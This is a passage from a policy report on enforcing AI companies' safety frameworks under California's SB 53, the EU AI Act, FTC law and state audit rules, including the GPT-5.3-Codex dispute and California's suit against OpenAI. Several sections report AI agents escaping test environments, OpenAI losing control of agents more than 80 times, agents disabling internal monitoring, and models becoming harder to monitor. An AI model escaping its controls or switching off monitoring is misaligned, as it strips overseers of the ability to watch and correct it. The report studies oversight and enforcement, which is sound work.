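SB 53 doesn't require a company to use its existing voluntary framework. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply. Gallagher, a critic who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

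OpenAI took the same course on 28 May 2026. It presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, and the document also serves as a public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applied the relevant parts to its legal obligations.

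| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Compliance with SB 53 and EU rules |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Models covered | Not tied to a legal compute threshold | Models that the laws cover, mainly once OpenAI has released them |
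| Dangers | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| Highest level for cyberattacks | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Response at that level | Halt development until standards for safeguards exist | "Appropriate safety mitigations", and no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

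The legal document covers more dangers and counts much smaller disasters as severe, although OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. Its important weakness is in the last row. A model at Tier 3 has essentially the abilities of a Critical model, but the section on safeguards contains no promise to halt development and allows it to continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable.

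So if OpenAI broke its promise to halt at Critical, the attorney general would first have to persuade a court that SB 53 makes the Preparedness Framework binding. He could cite the newer document's statement that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI could answer that it has named only one of them as its framework under California law, which seems the stronger argument.

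SB 53 still has some bearing on the voluntary document, because it bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. OpenAI could therefore violate the law by falsely claiming to have halted development, even if failing to halt was not itself a violation.

A company that could be fined for every lapse from an ambitious policy would probably write a less ambitious one. A separate legal document lets it keep the ambitious policy and change it as it learns. But courts are then least able to enforce the promises that would restrain the company most.

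### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about a month after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the warning levels on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out.

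OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without them and had therefore broken California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

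The two sides disagreed more about what the framework required than about the facts. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but it reviewed a model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI conceded in the system card that this could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal safeguards. It argued that the standard didn't apply.

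OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that every internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model needed the safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only for models with High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and OpenAI's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model lacked it. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

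Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model led global rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as a policy. A model that can hack but soon loses track of its goal is less likely to sabotage a company than one that can pursue a plan for days. OpenAI also raised the problem itself in a public document. But announcing a narrower reading of a promise on the day the model is released is much the same as revising the promise.

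OpenAI also applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for autonomy. According to the system card, US government testers saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't prove long-range autonomy, but if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would probably have required the safeguards.

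No public decision followed. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project renewed its complaint in July, after the Hugging Face incident. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, that the models in that incident had worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the lack of long-range autonomy. The article reported no ruling on the original complaint.

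A court would also have to decide which document bound OpenAI in February, because the Frontier Governance Framework did not appear until May. In its allegation, The Midas Project assumes that it was the Preparedness Framework. In a February article, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

### Watchdogs and whistleblowers

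The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under SB 53, so it has to rely on publicity and on persuading the attorney general to act. It compares what companies have promised with what they release.

This method can uncover a possible breach without confirming it. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities", so the Midas Project asked for them. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model, but she can't prove it.

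SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law therefore wouldn't necessarily settle a dispute over whether a developer owed a report.

Outsiders know even less about models that companies use only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential. The Codex dispute was about internal use, so public evidence would rarely resolve a similar dispute.

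Employees can fill some of this gap. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and normally inform its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

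Whistleblowers could provide the internal evidence needed for the counterfactual test. But SB 53's protections cover only employees whose jobs concern critical incidents, and other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature removed contractors from the bill's protections, although companies often use contractors to test models.

### California's suit against OpenAI

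The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but on a broader legal basis. His office had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and, around the end of September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, the office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

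The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that it had them under strict control. The suit claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

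The complaint's introduction also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The introduction doesn't mention SB 53 or the Preparedness Framework, and the statutes listed on the complaint's first page are those on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the "unlawful" practices that the Unfair Competition Law covers. It could also use the Preparedness Framework as evidence of what OpenAI had led people to expect.

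The older laws suit this case better than SB 53 in some ways. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas the state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Hugging Face incident also fits awkwardly into SB 53. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI and the state could argue at length about whether the incident qualifies.

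The civil penalties in the suit could be smaller or much larger than those under SB 53, depending on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two companies, the penalties would total $400,000. If a million customers were misled and the court counted each one as a violation by both companies, the total would be $5 billion.

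OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. In its complaint, however, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

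No court has decided any of this. OpenAI could lose even if it followed all its thresholds, because a nuisance claim concerns the danger it created for others. It could also win despite breaking an internal policy, if the state can't show that the breach was unlawful or that the company's public statements were misleading.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that the suit challenges an industry that has brought the state a lot of money. California AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report. Bonta's decision to sue anyway makes it harder to argue that the state would never act against its largest AI companies.

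### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also act against misleading promises, because federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A business that chose a model because of its developer's safety framework might have been misled in this way. The FTC doesn't need SB 53 to bring such a case, and it can bring one against a developer with any level of compute or revenue.

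The FTC could more easily challenge a claim about the present than a promise about the future. If a company says that it monitors every test when it monitors only half of them, the claim is false. If it promises to pause at a certain threshold and later changes its mind, the promise may still have been sincere when made. The FTC would then need to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it continued to advertise the promise after abandoning it.

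On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can end such an inquiry without accusing any company of wrongdoing.

Federal enforcement could become more important if Congress overrides state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House recommended this in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Companies would then have no duty under SB 53 to publish a framework, but the FTC could still act if they published one that misled customers.

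### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

Suppose one company promises that its filter will stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and the filter stops 97%. Another promises "appropriate" safeguards, and its filter stops 60%. Under SB 53, the first company has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, although the second company's model is much more dangerous. A lawyer advising either company would suggest replacing numerical targets with vague terms like "appropriate".

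Anthropic and OpenAI both had detailed policies, and each wrote another document for the law, which is good evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Gallagher concludes that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework because the framework is so easy to follow. Johnston called the alleged Codex violation especially embarrassing, given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

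But companies commonly made vague promises before anyone could be fined for breaking precise ones. xAI replaced "would" with "may" a month before California enacted SB 53, and its draft had been voluntary. The law also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because Anthropic had already written a separate document for SB 53. Competition gave both companies enough reason to avoid firm commitments.

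Even a fine too small to matter could lead companies to rewrite their policies if they fear the lawsuit more than the fine. A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, and a finding against the company would come up in other cases.

A company can still be liable under consumer protection law for a vague statement. "We test our models under robust safeguards" could mislead the public more than a precise promise that the company narrowly missed, and California's suit is partly about broad assurances of this kind. The safest course under consumer protection law is therefore to say as little as possible, but SB 53 limits that option by requiring large developers to address all ten subjects and report on each new model.

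Other companies may still decide to say less, investigate less or write less down, because the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions. These include the 80 losses of control and, according to the Associated Press, an October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Courts could counter this incentive by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly, and SB 53 already lets the penalty depend on the severity of the violation.

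Precise wording also has problems. OpenAI's definition of Critical is among the more specific, and in July Johnston thought a plain reading of it covered the models in the Hugging Face incident. But he accepted that OpenAI could dispute this, because the definition requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in that incident qualified. A numerical limit can also become a target. After xAI set its limit for dishonesty at 50%, it released a model that scored 49%.

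Gallagher reports Dean Ball's view that leaving the details to companies may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to choose the right standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write the standards, but she doesn't want companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting, where a non-profit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. With a similar system for AI, a company couldn't choose a vaguer definition of a dangerous model just before releasing one. No such board exists for AI, and it would face the same difficulty as companies in deciding which test results mean that a model is dangerous.

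## What changes when a government sets the threshold?

Companies can define danger vaguely because nobody else has written precise definitions. The EU's AI Act partly removes that choice by setting numerical thresholds that companies can't change. But those thresholds are for computing power, and some have much more legal force than others.

### The two compute thresholds

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether the Act treats a model as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more compute than this and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose the number because developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, or weights, on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six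 operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a billion-parameter model would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission calls 10^23 an indicative criterion. A model above it may fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and a versatile model below it may still count. The number appears in guidelines that are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them is relying on the court to agree with it.

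Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's working paper and final guidelines, shows that the working paper treated a threshold of 10^22 FLOP as a rebuttable presumption. The final guidelines raised the threshold tenfold and gave it less force. Governments, like companies, may loosen a threshold when the people it affects object. The Commission differed from companies in doing so after a public consultation and before the duties applied, when no particular company's release depended on the result.

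Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on 17 trillion tokens. The Act presumes that a model above this level poses systemic risk, meaning it could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. Its provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

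Compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets the legal test. That test, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, is whether the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is neither advanced nor dangerous enough.

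Suppose Tarn, the invented company, realises on 1 March that a training run will pass 10^25 FLOP on 10 April. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, before the model crosses the threshold. Tarn may include its arguments against the classification in the notification. If the Commission rejects them in June, the extra duties apply from 10 April. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when Tarn hears the decision. Tarn therefore can't postpone its duties by disputing the classification. Like a government that departs from an indicative EU exposure limit, Tarn may disagree with the number but can't stay silent about it.

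Both thresholds determine who is regulated, and neither forbids a capability. In the EU, a company that meets its duties may sell even a model that can help to make a weapon. Government rules for AI so far typically work this way. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found only a small number of governance frameworks from governments and international organisations, and these focused largely on transparency and risk assessment.

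### The Code of Practice

The Act requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risk but doesn't explain in detail how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes a method. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

Signatories promise to adopt a safety framework, and the Code limits what they can leave out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, always covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This probably explains why OpenAI's legal framework covers more dangers than its voluntary one. A company must also divide each risk into tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. This prevents one of the ways voluntary frameworks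 stall, which is that a company never defines the next level.

Companies still decide where the tiers begin and how much risk is acceptable. In METR's example, a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it can solve problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and succeeds half the time. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this definition or the safeguards that go with it. Another company could choose 20-hour problems and an 80% success rate without contradicting any number in the Code. The Commission could still object that the company had not reduced the risk enough, but it would have to argue this case by case.

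Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, but that chapter is the one that deals with risk tiers. Mistral had promised a safety framework at Seoul, and reviewers still couldn't find one in June 2026. The Code allows a company to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where necessary, so Mistral may have given the Commission a document that the public hasn't seen.

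Meta refused to sign the Code. This was lawful, so it carried no penalty, and Meta kept the same duties under the Act as everyone else. It did lose some goodwill, because the Commission promised that for the first year it would work especially closely with signatories and assume good faith if they hadn't yet carried out everything in the Code. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone during that year, so Meta lost little protection. It now has to persuade officials that its own methods are adequate, which may be more work than following the Code.

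| Part of the EU rules | What it settles | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Which models normally count as general-purpose | Guidance that binds no one, but that the Commission applies |
| 10^25 FLOP | Which models are presumed to pose systemic risk | Law: the provider must notify, and may rebut |
| Duties for systemic-risk models | Testing, reducing risk, reporting incidents, security | Law, with fines since August 2026 |
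| Code of Practice | An accepted way of meeting those duties | Voluntary |
| Risk tiers | Which capabilities call for which safeguards | The company's choice, open to challenge by the Commission |

### A year of duties without fines

The duties for new general-purpose models became legally binding on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. That year is a small test of how much a legal duty achieves without penalties.

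The results were mixed, but the largest developers mostly cooperated. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of advanced models signed the Code and were implementing it, and that its AI Office held technical "compliance dialogues" with them. An official confirmed in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* that OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about their models' break-ins in July 2026 before the public heard of them. They may have done so because of the duty to report serious incidents, but both companies also knew that within days or weeks the Commission would be able to fine them.

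Compliance was worse among less prominent companies, even with a duty that takes little work to meet. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that by late August 2026 the AI Office had written to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues. Some may have had an excuse, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, many companies seem to have treated an unenforced law much as they would have treated a recommendation.

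### What the Commission can do now

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. It still calls dialogue its "first tool of choice".

The EU's power to test models goes well beyond what outsiders have had under voluntary frameworks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the model's weights and source code. Officials can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. They may also appoint outside experts, so a company can't count on choosing who examines its model. Before appointing experts, officials consider whether they have had contracts with the company in at least the previous 12 months.

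In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This is the closest the EU comes to the halt that some companies once promised, but a dangerous capability alone isn't enough to trigger it. The Commission needs both an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. That is 1,200 times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and would be 15% of turnover for a company with €100 million. Because the 3% is based on the preceding year's turnover, a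 company that has since doubled its revenue would pay at most 1.5% of its current revenue.

These fines are maximums. Before imposing one, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must give the provider at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists grounds for a fine that include breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information and refusing access to a model. Failing to follow a threshold in the company's own framework isn't a separate ground. The Commission would have to show that the failure also broke a duty in the Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risk.

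### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. One set of requests covered training data and copyright, and the other covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release.

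Each request was binding, despite its misleading title, "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. But according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", and it can be fined for failing to do so.

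AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The inclusion of Chinese companies is notable because some of China's leading developers have never published a safety framework, and under a voluntary system outsiders have no way to question them.

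Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This reaction is natural, but if regulators treat an announcement like OpenAI's about Astra as an admission, the next company that is unsure whether its model meets a threshold has a reason to conclude that it falls just short.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

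No fine or formal finding followed in 2026. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A case would be difficult because the Act exempts some research and the break-ins happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during that research. The dispute would be about how the companies handled risk in testing, not whether any model had crossed a capability threshold.

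The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, roughly one for each company that received a request. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar figure for all of the office's AI safety staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain. The report judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

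### What auditors check in Illinois and New York

Some American states also want outsiders to check AI companies, but on narrower terms. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Like California's SB 53, it leaves the company to write its own framework, so the auditor checks whether the company followed that framework, not whether the threshold is in the right place. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same limit. An outside check there can hold a company to its published framework, but the state has set no capability level of its own to test a model against.

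Suppose Tarn's framework requires a filter for any model that scores above 70% on a biology test, and a new model scores 66%. A compliance auditor would confirm that Tarn ran the test on time and recorded the score correctly, and would conclude that no filter was due. Tarn would pass this audit even if someone who tested the model directly could get 78% by prompting it more skilfully, or could find that the questions have little to do with making a weapon.

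Compliance audits are still useful because outsiders can rarely see whether a company ran its tests. But certification under Responsible Care had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents, so audits may achieve little.

Annual audits will also be difficult in practice. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so an auditor would have to judge each decision by the wording in force when it was made. Where the wording is ambiguous, as OpenAI said of its own rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have to choose an interpretation, and that choice could affect the audit's result more than anything in the company's records.

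### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The usual objection to the EU's thresholds is that compute is a poor sign of danger. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes this case. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in which ones governments regulate, but the argument is still worth considering. Cohere says thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because they measure things with a direct, well-established link to harm, as low birth weight has to an infant's health. For AI, it argues, the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk are both uncertain.

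The first link is weak because developers can improve a model without much more training compute. They can clean the data, train a small model on the answers of a better one, or let the finished model use tools and reason for longer. Cohere points out that Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion). However, this example compares the models' sizes rather than the compute used to train them, and a small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a large one. The second link depends on factors that compute doesn't measure, such as who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risk, for instance because they reach very many people.

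A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take only about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, so a new model could have it and escape the presumption. Meanwhile, if the leading developers triple their compute each year, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP over the same two years, and the threshold also catches models that are no longer among the most advanced. As recently as July 2024, Cohere complained in its primer that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds.

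The Act has remedies for both errors, but they take time and staff. Designation and rebuttal can correct the errors for individual models, and the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. A government threshold is hard to drop only if dropping it requires a legislature to act. An earlier American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP was set by a White House order in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

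The main argument for compute thresholds is that they are easy to check. Cohere concedes that compute is quantifiable and that outsiders can verify it, often early in development. A company using 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. An inspector with the chip count and the dates could confirm this in an afternoon, whereas an uplift trial takes weeks and may be inconclusive. Companies can also forecast their compute, so they can't plausibly claim to be surprised when they cross the threshold.

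But verification is easy only for someone who can see the records. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, criticises the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about compute. The Commission can demand the records, since providers have to document the computing resources they used, but it can't easily do so when a company never notified it and it doesn't know about the training run. What to count is also open to dispute, as Cohere notes, because developers have no agreed way of calculating FLOP.

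The objections to using compute are much stronger when it is used to decide what is safe than when it is used to decide whom to question. A company wrongly caught by the 10^25 presumption has to write a notification and some arguments, which is a small burden for anyone who can afford such a training run. Missing a capable model that falls below the threshold is the more serious error, and the EU depends on its scientific panel or its own small staff to notice one. No government has found a measure of dangerous capability that is as easy to use as compute, which is a large part of why the EU left the risk tiers to the companies.

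## Do voluntary thresholds lead to common limits or delay them?

Lawmakers can hardly write a precise limit without a good measure of dangerous capability. Some people conclude that companies should try out voluntary thresholds first, and that the law should later require everyone to follow the ones that work. Others expect the trial to suit the companies so well that it never ends, and say that a company that follows its own threshold falls behind rivals that don't follow theirs.

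### The case for starting without legal force

The argument for starting with voluntary rules is that measurement is immature, companies hold most of the knowledge, practice shows which rules are workable, and law then adopts them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly defended this approach in June 2026. He wrote that AI's radical effects had not yet appeared, and that it was hard to design the right policies without knowing what form those effects would take. He said safety advocates had therefore focused on measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws, but that these were not enough.

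Methods for measuring AI capabilities are immature. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and 40%. A later model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that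 Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far more dangerous. Pachocki did not give a first limit or a starting date, according to Business Standard.

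These weaknesses are a good reason to make a limit easy to correct, but a weaker reason to leave it without legal force. The EU's compute threshold is also crude, yet companies above it must notify the Commission. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports an objection to any system of approving models one at a time, from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies would carry on dangerously, but with approval. They were criticising a proposal for government approval, but their objection is even stronger when a company approves its own model.

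Companies do hold most of the knowledge, partly because they keep it secret. OpenAI's perplexity scores were internal until Pachocki published them, and comparable figures from other companies are not available. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, citing TechCrunch, says that Anthropic kept much of the evidence confidential for commercial reasons. A doubling of the pace of progress is one of the conditions for crossing Anthropic's own threshold for automated research, so it matters how close to double the pace was. This secrecy is an argument for compulsory disclosure.

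There is better evidence that practice teaches something useful. In September Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have withheld some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. A legislator who wants to require embedded evaluators now knows that the law must specify what the evaluators may see. But a voluntary trial shows only what a company finds workable on terms it is willing to accept.

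Governments have sometimes made voluntary practices law, as when the EU made its indicative renewable energy targets binding. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that California and New York now require companies to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done voluntarily. Amodei gave a good reason for such laws in a June 2025 opinion piece, summarised in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He argued that leading companies already disclosed their safety plans, but that their incentive to do so might change as models became more powerful.

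The same can happen to thresholds. The two states required publication, which is a relatively light burden on companies, but neither set a capability level at which a company must stop. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the most demanding part of the voluntary practice, before any legislature had copied it.

### Does a voluntary scheme relieve the pressure for law?

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argue that weak rules can be as harmful as none because they make the industry's existing conduct look legitimate. They cite facial recognition as a precedent. When calls for a ban on police use grew in 2019, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that made audits optional and fell well short of a ban. This example concerns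 a weak law, but a voluntary scheme could weaken demand for a strong law in the same way.

The record since 2023 is mixed. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and President Trump obtained another set in September 2026. Congress passed no law on frontier models in between, but some states did. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes a wave of state laws partly to alarm about more powerful models and the recent break-ins by AI agents. California, New York and Illinois would probably not have acted if voluntary promises had satisfied their legislators.

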